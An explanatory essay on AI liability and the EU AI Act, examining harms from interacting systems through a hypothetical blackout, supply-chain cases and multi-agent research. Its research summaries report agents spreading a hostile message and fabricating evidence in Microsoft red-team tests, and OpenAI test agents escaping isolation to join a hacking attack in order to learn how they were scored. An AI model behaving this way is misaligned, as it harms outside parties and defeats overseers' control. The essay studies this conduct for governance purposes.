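# AI Rules That Assume One Identifiable Operator, and Harms Caused by Many Interacting Systems

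## What does it mean for a rule to assume a single operator?

Most laws on artificial intelligence describe a kind of AI system, identify the party responsible for it, and require that party to test the system, monitor it in use and report what goes wrong. European Union legislators took this approach from product safety law, where a lift or a toy has a manufacturer whom inspectors can contact. The approach depends on being able to trace a harm to a particular system, and that system to someone who is accountable for it.

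The first link weakens when different firms' AI systems act on one another, or act at the same time on the same market or power line. The result can be an interaction harm, which several systems produce together and none would have produced alone. Every firm involved may have followed every rule that applied to its own system. A rule assumes a single operator if nobody can apply it until the question "whose system did this?" has one answer.

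### The parties

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes a series of actions to pursue a goal, with limited human supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) contrasts agents with earlier AI products, which gave one output for each human request. Its opening example is a small office shop that the company Anthropic had its model Claude run. Claude picked the stock, set the prices and repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost.

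The operator is the person or firm that answers for running an AI system. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides that position among several roles. Under *Article 3*, as published online by the European Commission, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. The Act uses "operator" as an umbrella term for both, along with importers, distributors and some others. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the umbrella term lets legislators write some provisions for everyone and still fit different duties to different roles. A rule that assumes a single operator may well put duties on four or five companies, but it assumes that they are all connected with the same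 system.

The principal and the venue also matter. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A household that lets an agent control its water heater is the agent's principal, while the firm that runs the agent as a service is its operator. The venue is the exchange, marketplace, platform or network on which systems with different owners interact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call much the same thing the "substrate" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government. They argue that governance has to cover the substrate as well as the agents on it.

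### Three firms and one transformer

In a hypothetical case, a neighbourhood transformer, which steps grid voltage down for homes, can carry 1,000 kilowatts (kW). One winter night, the homes it serves draw 650 kW before any AI agent acts. Home-energy agents from three firms charge cars and heat water when electricity is cheap, and all of them follow the same price signal. When the price drops, each firm's agents add 150 kW to the load.

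One firm's agents bring the load to 800 kW, and two firms' agents bring it to 950 kW. With all three, the load reaches 1,100 kW and the transformer fails. (Real transformers tolerate some overload for a while, but in this example the limit is hard.) The power goes out and a patient on a home ventilator is injured. Each firm had tested its own agents and found them safe, with 200 kW to spare.

No firm's test was wrong, no agent malfunctioned, and the firms had no dealings with one another. If any one firm's 150 kW were removed, the load would be 950 kW and there would be no blackout. Each firm's 150 kW was therefore a but-for cause of the blackout, meaning an act without which the harm would not have happened. It was also harmless by itself, and a lawyer could build a case on either fact.

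Reid and colleagues describe the same pattern among energy-management agents that share a transmission line. Each agent's draw makes sense for its own task, but the total exceeds the line's capacity. This can happen even if the agents have no contact with one another, as long as they react the same way to a common signal.

### Duties before harm, liability after it

Before the blackout, the law can impose duties to test, monitor and report. Afterwards, it can impose liability, the obligation to compensate the injured person. Both require a named party. Only someone with access to an agent's code and logs can test or monitor it, and an authority that never receives a report needs to know whom to fine. Liability requires a defendant whom a court can find and who has the assets to pay the judgment. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, call this quality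 "addressability", meaning that others can identify the party, communicate with it and make it bear consequences.

Duties and liability are separate, so a firm may owe damages despite performing every duty, or owe nothing after neglecting one because the neglect did no harm. Different statutes often govern them. The EU AI Act mainly imposes duties and, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, gives citizens no private right to sue, so the ventilator patient would have to rely on other law.

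The Act ties post-market monitoring, which takes place after a product goes on sale, closely to the single system. The definition covers what providers do to collect and review experience with the AI systems that they themselves put on the market or into service. If three energy firms monitored in this way, each would track its own 150 kW, and none would have a record of the 1,100 kW figure that mattered.

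### The problem of many hands

It was hard to assign responsibility among many contributors before AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that so many officials contribute to a government decision in so many ways that it becomes hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He named this the problem of many hands. The usual answers were to blame people according to their rank or to blame the body as a whole, and he thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He proposed judging each official personally by a causal test (did this person's act or omission help bring about the outcome?) and a volitional test (did the person act without ignorance or compulsion?).

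A well-known excuse under the causal test is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that if the excuse works for one person, it works for everyone else too, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of other sufficient causes. The three energy firms cannot use the excuse, because the transformer holds if any one of them stays out. If a fourth firm added another 150 kW, the load would be 1,250 kW. Thompson's adjustment is meant for cases like this, where each firm could correctly say that the other three would have caused the blackout without it.

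The three firms have a better defence under the volitional test, because none of them knew what the others' agents would do. For Thompson, ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and it is negligent if a competent official should have expected that kind of trouble. A competent energy firm probably should have expected its rivals' agents to follow the same price signal, since a price signal exists to move demand. But it could have expected this without knowing how many agents would respond. A firm cannot run its rivals' agents in its own laboratory, which Reid and colleagues call the joint evaluation gap. They suggest that the firm simulate plausible counterparts, such as further copies of its own agent, and warn that the results depend heavily on the firm's assumptions. For the transformer, simulating copies would have been enough, since three copies of one firm's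 fleet plus the base load make 1,100 kW, but the firm would still have needed to know the base load and the number of its rivals.

Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem of many hands to computing in a 1996 essay. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, revisit that essay with Nissenbaum as a co-author, and set out the four levels at which she saw the problem arise:

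- Companies produce software without any one person being responsible for all the decisions.
- Separate groups of engineers write separate modules, and often build on code from outside.
- Whole software systems interact with, or depend on, other software systems.
- Hardware and software fail together, so that it is hard to say which was at fault.

The transformer case belongs mainly to the level of interacting systems, and it differs from Nissenbaum's account in one respect. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she held that blame requires both causation and fault, and she worried that many hands obscure causation. In the blackout, fault is hard to find but causation is plain, because household meters could show fairly exactly how much power each firm's agents drew.

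### The case for naming one operator

Naming a responsible party in advance is a reasonable answer to the problem of many hands. Thompson proposes a version of this, in which organisations appoint overseers to monitor their structure and make or recommend changes. If a disaster still happens, everyone knows whom to hold to account, however many people contributed to it. He concedes that, ironically, appointing overseers adds to the number of people involved.

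Much of the argument is about incentives. A firm that bears the cost of its agent's failures has good reason to rewrite the agent if it can. That reason weakens when responsibility is spread over everybody. As Thompson puts it, "If everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it".

Enforcement is also easier when a rule assumes a single operator. The EU's AI Office, which shares enforcement of the AI Act with national authorities, had about 125 staff in late 2025, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, and their work ranged from robotics to policy analysis. An office of that size can demand test records from a named provider, but it could hardly work out from scratch, for each incident, which of several dozen contributors did what.

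A rule that assumes a single operator also gives the injured person someone to sue. Leibo and colleagues point to maritime law, where shipowners were often abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Courts allowed claimants to proceed against the ship itself, and if the owner did not appear and pay, the court could have the vessel or its cargo sold. The rule was meant to give claimants a defendant within reach and did not depend on any view of what a ship is.

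Although Reid and colleagues examine failures that no single organisation can control, they still want an identifiable party to be accountable for each agent, the business process it carries out and the limits placed on it.

Leibo and colleagues doubt that a named owner will always be enough. An owner may die while the agent keeps running, hide, or plead that they could not have foreseen what the agent did. These objections are serious, but they mostly concern agents with too few people to hold responsible. In the transformer case, all three firms are known and within reach of a court, but no one is responsible for their combined effect. Thompson's remedy is also hard to apply here because it needs somebody with the authority to appoint the overseer. A company's board has that authority inside the company, but nobody has it over three competitors unless a regulator, or the company that owns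 the power network, takes on the job.

### Supply chains and independent systems

Much writing on AI and many hands is about supply chains, in which several firms build one system. In Cooper and colleagues' account, one group defines the task and chooses the data, another trains the model, and both may start from a pre-trained model that a large company released for general use. A bias can enter with the data and grow at each later stage. Finding its origin is laborious, but Cooper and colleagues regard this as a technical challenge that people can meet. Contracts often link these firms, and the chain usually ends in one product with one provider's name on it. The law can place the duty on that provider and leave it to settle with its suppliers.

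The arrangement has gaps even when applied to a single product. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that firms at the end of the chain rely on information from firms further up, which may arrive late or in too little detail. They add that the makers of the outside tools on which agents depend often count as neither model providers nor system providers under the EU Act. Better disclosure or wider definitions could repair some of these gaps.

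Independent systems that interact in use have no such centre. The three energy firms have no contract with one another, and no final assembler combined their agents. Gardhouse and colleagues treat such settings as a complication on top of the supply chain, because an effective response requires information about the whole ecosystem that no actor can obtain alone.

How much this matters depends on what rules the agents share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment, under rules set by agreement or by a mediating party such as a marketplace. Open environments have no central authority. Shared standards are voluntary, and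 an agent's safest assumption is that any counterpart may be hostile.

The same home-energy agents could fall into any of the tiers. If one firm ran all three fleets, its own test would have shown 1,100 kW, and a rule that assumes a single operator would work as its drafters intended. If the network company made each of the three firms accept a limit of 115 kW when prices were low, the load would peak at 995 kW and the firms would be under federated governance. The venue's owner would then hold the decisive control, and a court might reasonably ask whether it should share responsibility.

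As the example stands, the firms share a transformer and a price signal but no rules, which puts them in the open tier. Any one of them could have prevented the blackout by holding its agents back, but its customers would have paid more for electricity that night while its rivals' customers would not. Reid and colleagues expect such restraint to lose out under repeated competition unless a shared rule enforces it.

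## Which harms come from interaction between AI systems, and how common are they?

The transformer blackout is hypothetical, and how much the law should change in response to such cases depends on how often real ones occur. Some interaction harms have occurred in actual use, others have occurred in experiments, and the rest are so far supported only by argument. It also matters whether the agents had one owner or several.

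*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible failures into three kinds: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The kinds differ by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. Conflict, in Hammond and colleagues' broad sense, means that agents with partly different goals, whether or not they are hostile, reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. The transformer blackout counts as conflict because slightly slower charging would have been better for all three firms' customers than losing power. Collusion is cooperation that harms someone else, as when pricing programs keep petrol prices high, and it is a matter for competition law.

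Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination with two versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They trained one on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they move left. The models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations with this training, compared with 2 of 40 without it. Each trained model followed the rules it had been taught, so it would probably have passed a test on its own. But the researchers deliberately created the conflict, and it is easy to solve on real roads because every car in a country has to follow the same rule.

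Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' goals and could get worse as agents become more capable.

### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a system's output comes back to it as input. Suppose two firms' trading agents both sell when a price falls, and each firm's selling pushes the price down another 0.6% for every 1% fall. If either firm tested its agents alone, a 1% fall would lead to further falls of 0.6%, 0.36% and so on, and the price would settle about 2.5% below where it started. With both firms in the market, each fall is 1.2 times as large as the one before. After ten rounds, a single fall is about 6%, and the slide continues until something outside the loop stops it.

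This mechanism has operated in real markets, among programs with different owners. The standard example is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies found that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. These programs were much simpler than today's agents but, like them, acted so fast that people had little time to step in.

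For agents built on language models, the evidence is experimental. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a memory, messaging and the controls of a computer. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. A researcher who was not their owner told two agents to reply to each other's posts and add a follow-up question each time. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (units of text), roughly the length of a short book. One of the two agents also set up a background job to check for new messages indefinitely.

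Other attempts to start a loop were less successful. One agent, asked to watch its files until nothing changed, stopped after about three minutes. For about six minutes, another mistook its own posts for a twin's. The nine-day loop wasted some computing, and both agents in it seem to have had the same owner. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they happen. They add that humans started most of the agents' actions and that the agents rarely used their tools for working unprompted.

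### Cascading errors

An error cascades when one system passes it on and the next treats it as fact. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or in a humorous tone. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the original article. Its score fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

If every rewrite lost the same share of the remaining answers, that share would be about 6%. A publisher that checked only its own rewrite would find about 94% of those answers intact and might reasonably approve it. The experiment probably overstates the problem somewhat, because a short humorous version omits facts as well as getting them wrong. One laboratory also ran every step, so the comparison to separate publishers is only an analogy.

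Cascades can also start with an attack. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents acted on behalf of different people. One hostile message spread through all six agents in a test group, exposing private data at each step. It circulated for over twelve minutes, and the agents' principals paid for more than 100 model calls. In another test, the researchers planted a false accusation through one agent. It drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which added made-up evidence.

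These tests come closer than *Agents of Chaos* to the situation that worries lawyers, because the agents had different principals. Unlike the transformer case, they involved a wrongdoer, but that person was hard to find. Nothing in the public activity linked the accusation to the attacker, and the principal whose agent posted it had neither written nor approved it. The platform also had an owner with some control over events. The hostile message stopped only when the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take.

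Results from smaller settings may not carry over to a network. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which consumers' agents deal with restaurants' agents. Microsoft reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to manipulation in this market, while OpenAI's GPT-5 struggled in a larger network. Both the model and the setting changed, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the network.

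### Identical reactions by copies of one model

Suppose a hundred firms each run one agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of misreading its instructions on a given day. If the errors are independent, about one firm a day has a problem, and there is practically no chance that all hundred have one on the same day. If the agents are copies of one model and receive the same input, they may all fail together about once every hundred days. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, and a regulator could not tell which case applied by testing a single agent.

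Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models, because only well-resourced companies can afford to build the most advanced ones. Reid and colleagues add that these agents can all share the same flaw, which has no equivalent in a human workforce. For agents with different owners, the risk from shared flaws is still mainly inferred from how the industry is organised. This mechanism fits existing law best, since all the firms would have bought from the same model provider.

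Similarity between agents might even help them avoid conflict, a possibility Hammond and colleagues discuss. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a copy of itself should cooperate because the copy will probably make the same choice. But in an experiment on a shared energy reserve, copies of one model did not limit their use when restraint was needed.

### Depletion of a shared resource

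A fish stock or an energy reserve can renew itself if its users leave enough behind. If each user takes what it needs, together they can take more than the resource replaces, leaving less for everyone later. Hammond and colleagues report a 2024 test of this by Piatti and colleagues, called GovSim, in which groups of language-model agents managed a simulated fishery, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Of the 15 models tested, even the most advanced prevented collapse in only 54% of cases.

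In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) asked when depletion starts and whether the agents could have avoided it. Their reserve follows the logistic rule biologists use for fish stocks. Each round, it regains r × S × (1 − S/K), where S is the current level, K is the capacity and r is the rate of renewal. It regains the most when it is half full.

For example, a reserve with a capacity of 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and a renewal rate of 0.4 regains 100 kWh a round when it holds 500 kWh, but only 75 when it holds 250. Four households that each want 30 kWh a round could keep the reserve at 500 indefinitely by accepting 25 each. If they take the full 30, they use 120 in total, so the level drops by 20 in the first round and the reserve refills more slowly every round after that.

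In the experiment, each of four agents managed electricity for a user with a surplus by day and a shortage at night. Each agent was told to keep its own service running. It could store energy privately, contribute to a shared reserve, draw from that reserve or reduce its own demand. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken. Each run used four copies of one model from the GPT, Gemini or Grok family.

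All three families preserved the reserve when demand was at or below the maximum replacement rate, but overdrew it when demand was 10% or 20% higher. At 20%, the agents' requests over the first twelve rounds averaged 1.21 times the maximum replacement, or about everything they needed. The reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7, after which the agents had to rely more on backup energy and the store lost capacity.

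Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then calculated that a single planner acting for the whole group would have sustained the reserve. Four purely self-interested users would also have sustained it if each valued service in the next round at 95% of service in the current one. The agents behaved like much less patient users and damaged their own later supply.

This weakens the case for treating depletion as nobody's fault. In the classic tragedy of the commons, each user acts sensibly in its own interest and the group still loses. Here each agent was short-sighted even when judged by its own instructions, and a developer could have discovered this by running four copies together. A regulator could call that short-sightedness a defect in each product. The result might also be different if the agents could make agreements. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite the economist Elinor Ostrom, who showed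 that human communities can sustain shared resources through monitoring and graduated penalties.

Consumer agents could put similar pressure on everyday services. Hammond and colleagues give an example, so far only hypothetical, of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This would be a nuisance from one user, but the booking system could become useless if thousands did it.

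### Joint capabilities: many agents, one owner

Agents may also achieve together what none could alone. The clearest observed case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages through a shared internal service. Many then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

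*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. METR concluded that they had reached milestones they could not have reached separately, partly because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk and shared the results. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts and warn that these tools were often unreliable, so some of the finer details are uncertain.

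The incident shows that interaction between agents can harm an outside company. It is weak evidence of a gap in rules that assume a single operator, because one company, OpenAI, launched all the agents, ran the service they used to communicate and held the transcripts. A regulator would know whom to question, and OpenAI had the authority to stop every agent. If the 1,200 agents had belonged to 1,200 customers, an investigator would have had to collect records from each customer to see the pattern. Nobody has documented an attack on a similar scale by agents belonging to many separate customers.

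### How often do agents of different owners interact?

Serious harms from interactions between language-model agents with different owners appear to be rare so far, partly because firms seldom let such agents deal freely with one another. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services and start-ups that supply agents. In mid-2026, they found that many organisations had several agents but rarely designed them to coordinate. Coding tools were an exception, since some start several worker agents to handle parts of a task. Agents for internal use mostly wrote code, did research or helped with scheduling, and might come across a colleague's agent in a shared document, calendar or codebase.

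Firms placed tighter limits on agents that dealt with the public. These agents typically extracted information from submitted documents or answered customers' questions by following a handbook. In systems that combined several agents, one agent usually handed the whole task to another with its full context, and often only one was active at a time. This makes loops and misunderstandings unlikely. Most of the start-ups that Reid and colleagues knew of were selling tightly restricted agents, though the researchers thought start-ups might be the first to find uses for more autonomous ones.

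This is good evidence about how cautious firms work, but a poor basis for estimating totals. The study's acknowledgments list ten people who advised on industry practice, and the study describes its findings as a snapshot of a fast-moving field. It also leaves out direct dealings between two consumers' agents, where company controls would matter least.

Consumer agents are the main reason to expect more contact between AI systems. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home doesn't need approval from a risk department, and can give the agent a broad goal and considerable freedom. Reid and colleagues report that such agents are starting to use companies' customer services. A customer may therefore connect a firm's agent to an outside one, even if the firm never chose to do so.

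Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how fast interaction between agents can grow. Shapira and colleagues cite a figure of 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks, although registrations don't show how many people were behind them. One of their own agents posted there about deleting a researcher's secret password. Another agent then put it on a public "arrests" list for credential theft, although the researcher had asked for the deletion. The agents had different owners and interacted publicly, but the false accusation affected only an agent, not a person. A similar post about a named person could have been defamatory, and that person would have needed to find out whose agent had written it.

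Researchers are starting to build tests for these conditions. *WeClawArena* (2026) gives each simulated user separate files, records, tools and approval rules, and lets agents interact only if their users have a social or working relationship. It counts a task as unsolved if the agents don't make the required changes to the records, even if their conversation is plausible.

An agent that can make payments could empty its owner's account during a nine-day loop, as well as waste computing time. Reid and colleagues list payment systems among the infrastructure that agents may come to share, and the agents on Microsoft's test platform already had wallets and a marketplace. Neither is evidence of how much money agents now spend in ordinary commerce.

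## Whom does the EU AI Act make responsible?

Under the EU's AI Act, a firm's duties depend on its role in relation to a particular AI system and on that system's purpose. A firm that builds software to rank job applicants will soon have many duties, while a firm whose AI agents charge cars when electricity is cheap has very few, even if those agents help cause a blackout.

The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and safety components in critical infrastructure among its examples. Most other systems have light requirements or none. Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other firms build into their own products.

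### What each role owes

The Act places the most duties on the provider of a high-risk system. Article 16, in the marked-up text of Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists twelve. Before selling the system, the provider must make sure it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness, and put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against those requirements. The provider must also put its name and address on the system or its papers, so that an inspector knows whom to contact. After the sale, it must keep the technical documentation for ten years and any logs under its control for at least six months. If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the rules, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system.

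Deployers have lighter duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check that any input data they control suits the system's purpose, and monitor the system in use. If they have reason to think that normal use could endanger people's health, safety or rights, they must stop using the system and tell the authorities and the provider or distributor. They have further duties after a serious incident.

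The deployer monitors the system based on the provider's instructions, so those instructions matter a good deal for interaction harms. If the provider wrote nothing about other firms' agents, the deployer has no specific reason to watch for them.

Article 53 covers providers of general-purpose models, whatever their customers do with the models. These providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model is powerful enough to count as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties.

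### How a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 turns a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party into the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, though a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which means changing it in a way that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects its compliance or its purpose.
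- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the new purpose makes it high-risk.

For example, an employer might buy an office assistant meant for drafting emails and set it to rank job applicants. The employer would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to carry out a conformity assessment of a product it did not build. The assistant's maker would no longer be the provider of that specific system, but it would still have to give the employer documentation, describe known weaknesses and provide technical access for testing. The maker would be exempt from giving this help if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. An employer who overlooked that restriction could have to meet all of the provider's duties without any of this information.

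Article 25 therefore moves the provider's role from one firm to another rather than dividing it between them. This keeps enforcement simple, and it is one of the clearest signs that the Act assumes a single operator.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies it with an AI model, tool, service or component to make a written agreement. The agreement sets out what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give so that the provider can comply with the Act. Suppliers that offer their tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

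### Why most consumer agents are not high-risk

The Act has no category for AI agents, and the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* argues that it doesn't need one. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and, as a whole, counts as an AI system, so the existing definitions cover it and the rules for both general-purpose models and AI systems apply. The Commission calls its thinking preliminary, and the AI Office may develop further strategies if the risks call for them. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but they question how many of its duties apply to agents and how well those duties work.

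A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The provider largely determines this intended purpose, because the Act defines it as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

In the transformer example, the three firms sell agents that charge cars and heat water cheaply. The nearest high-risk category is safety components in critical infrastructure. But the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act in July, narrows "safety function" to cover only systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce danger. Its preamble excludes systems meant only for purposes such as convenience, automation or better performance,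 a description that fits home-energy agents fairly well.

The ventilator patient's lawyer could try another part of the definition, which covers components whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. That would be difficult to argue, because none of the agents failed or malfunctioned, and it is doubtful that an agent in a customer's home is a component of the electricity network. The households have no deployer's duties because their use is personal. Each firm is the provider of a system outside the high-risk class, and may also be its deployer if it runs the agent as a service, but neither role requires it to test how its agents affect the transformer.

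Even high-risk status might not have prevented the blackout. The Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes unintended uses that result from interaction with other AI systems, and Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand errors and faults that arise from such interaction. But the energy agents did what their providers intended, and the three firms' combined demand was not an error in any one agent. A regulator could still argue that each firm should have foreseen the risk from its rivals' agents. It would have to rely on the general duty to manage risk, since no provision covers the combined load.

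An agent that books restaurants or compares prices would also usually fall outside the high-risk class. General assistants are harder to classify. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026 and opened a consultation. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the draft treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if those materials showed that high-risk uses were feasible and foreseeable. An assistant advertised for any office task might therefore be high-risk, unlike an agent that only charges cars.

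The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft also extends to interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions, if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. A provider could probably not escape the rules by splitting a recruitment tool into separate modules for reading CVs, scoring them and sorting the scores. This extension would not cover the energy agents, because they do not coordinate with one another and have no high-risk purpose, separately or together.

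### Four firms and one job applicant

Suppose firm A offers a general-purpose model. Firm B uses it to build an agent that ranks applicants for nursing jobs, and firm C, a private hospital, uses the agent to hire. The agent checks applicants' licences through firm D's web service, which returns a blank if D has no record of a foreign licence. Human users know to telephone and ask, but the agent treats the blank as a missing qualification and puts a well-qualified nurse at the bottom of the list.

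Under Article 53, A must, among other duties, inform B about the model's capabilities and limitations. Because B's system is high-risk, A also needs a written agreement with B under Article 25(4). A's documents might warn that the model tends to fill gaps with assumptions, but A has probably never heard of D.

B is the provider of a high-risk system and must meet all the obligations in Article 16. It was best placed to catch the mistake, since it could have tested what the agent does with a blank result. B would have had less chance of catching it if D had changed its service after the test, or if the agent had found D's service without B's help.

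C is the deployer. It must follow B's instructions, tell applicants that it is using an agent, and assign a competent person to oversee it. An experienced recruiter who read the whole list might have wondered why the nurse ranked so low. But C has no duty to find out which outside services the agent calls, unless B's instructions mention them. If C had connected D's service itself, it might have become the provider by making a substantial modification. That would depend on whether B had foreseen new tools in its conformity assessment and whether the connection affected the system's compliance.

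It is unclear whether the Act makes D responsible. D is not a deployer, and if its register is an ordinary database, it isn't a provider of an AI system either. Article 25(4), read literally, covers D because D supplies a service that a high-risk system uses. But the paragraph imposes duties through written agreements, and D has signed none. D may not know that an AI agent uses its register. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE (Centre on Regulation in Europe), leaves open whether such services are exempt. Offering the service for free would not be enough to exempt D, because the exemption is for open-source licences, which web services typically lack.

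D could also cite the Act's preamble, which, as Schnurr points out, refers to inputs that the provider incorporated into the system. A service that the agent found while running would fit that description poorly.

Supervision of the four firms is also divided. The Commission, through its AI Office, alone enforces the rules for A's model, while national authorities supervise B and C. Under amendments by the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, the AI Office would normally supervise B's agent too if A and B belonged to the same corporate group. A national authority would still supervise C, and D might have no supervisor under the Act.

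### Divided knowledge

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that dividing duties by role leaves important knowledge scattered across firms. Model providers generally have more technical expertise and money, while system providers and deployers know more about where an agent works and what people use it for. A cannot fully anticipate a risk that appears only when B's agent combines A's model with D's blank results. B can test the combination, but it needs A to tell it about the model's weaknesses. Risk management therefore has to continue after deployment and use information from several firms.

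They see a deeper problem in the Act's assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each firm's role is distinct. All three are less likely to hold when an agent chooses its own tools. In the recruitment case, the set of services that affects an applicant's chances can change from one search to the next, after B has finished its assessment.

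Gardhouse and colleagues focus on high-risk agents that run on a model with systemic risk, where the Act imposes the most duties. If the Act leaves gaps there, it probably leaves gaps for a shopping assistant too. But they analyze legal texts and institutions, and their analysis can't yet be tested against enforcement because the high-risk duties have not started to apply. They also see advantages in dividing the work. It is more reliable for A to stop its model from revealing sensitive training data than for every firm building on the model to add its own safeguard.

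### Passing information along the chain

Schnurr examines how far information sharing could repair the division. On its face, Article 25(4) calls for a separate agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier. One of Schnurr's examples is a financial adviser that combines four specialist agents, for data analysis, trading analysis, execution and risk. If a firm bought this package to build a high-risk system, and each agent ran on a different company's model, the firm would need five agreements, one with the seller and four with model companies that may not know the firm exists.

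Schnurr would let the information pass through existing contracts. The firm would make one agreement with the seller, and the seller would get what it needed from the model companies. This is more practical, but Article 25(4) barely covers agreements further up the chain, and Schnurr wants regulators to give guidance on them.

Under the same proposal, suppliers would have duties only if they had a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, so D would have none. Schnurr worries that rules for high-risk systems could otherwise spread to ordinary digital services, and that suppliers might refuse to serve fields such as medicine if they faced vague or excessive demands. The concern is reasonable, but large suppliers also have a commercial interest in limiting their duties. CERRE lists Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft among the members that gave support or input to the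 series of papers, but states that the views are the author's own.

The proposal is least convincing for a service like D's. Schnurr also suggests that the more an input affects a system's risks, the more information the provider should be able to request about it. B should then be able to request a great deal from D, since D's answer can decide whether an applicant counts as qualified. But the suggestion applies only to suppliers with a contract, and D has none. B could avoid the problem by limiting its agent to licence registers that will sign an agreement. A regulator might well expect B to do so for a check this important.

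None of this would have helped with the transformer. The energy firms are competitors and supply nothing to one another, so Article 25(4) gives them no reason to exchange figures, however regulators interpret it.

### One firm in several roles

One reply to this critique is that the Act defines its roles broadly and does not exempt firms outside the EU. An agent on sale in the EU should therefore have a provider, even if it is hard to say exactly where the agent ends. The European Commission's position that existing definitions are sufficient partly supports this reply.

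One firm can also hold several roles. Schnurr gives the example of OpenAI, which provides both its GPT models and ChatGPT, the system built on them. If OpenAI used its own agent to rank job applicants, it would be the deployer too. It would then have most of the knowledge that is scattered among A, B and C, including the model's test results, the agent's design and the hiring records. A regulator could demand that OpenAI put these together.

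The reply is persuasive for integrated companies, and good contracts could achieve something similar in a supply chain, but it fails for independent systems. If each of the three energy firms developed its own model, turned it into an agent and ran the service itself, each would hold every role that mattered. Each would know everything about its own 150 kW but nothing about the other firms' 300 kW, and the transformer would still fail.

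### What applies now

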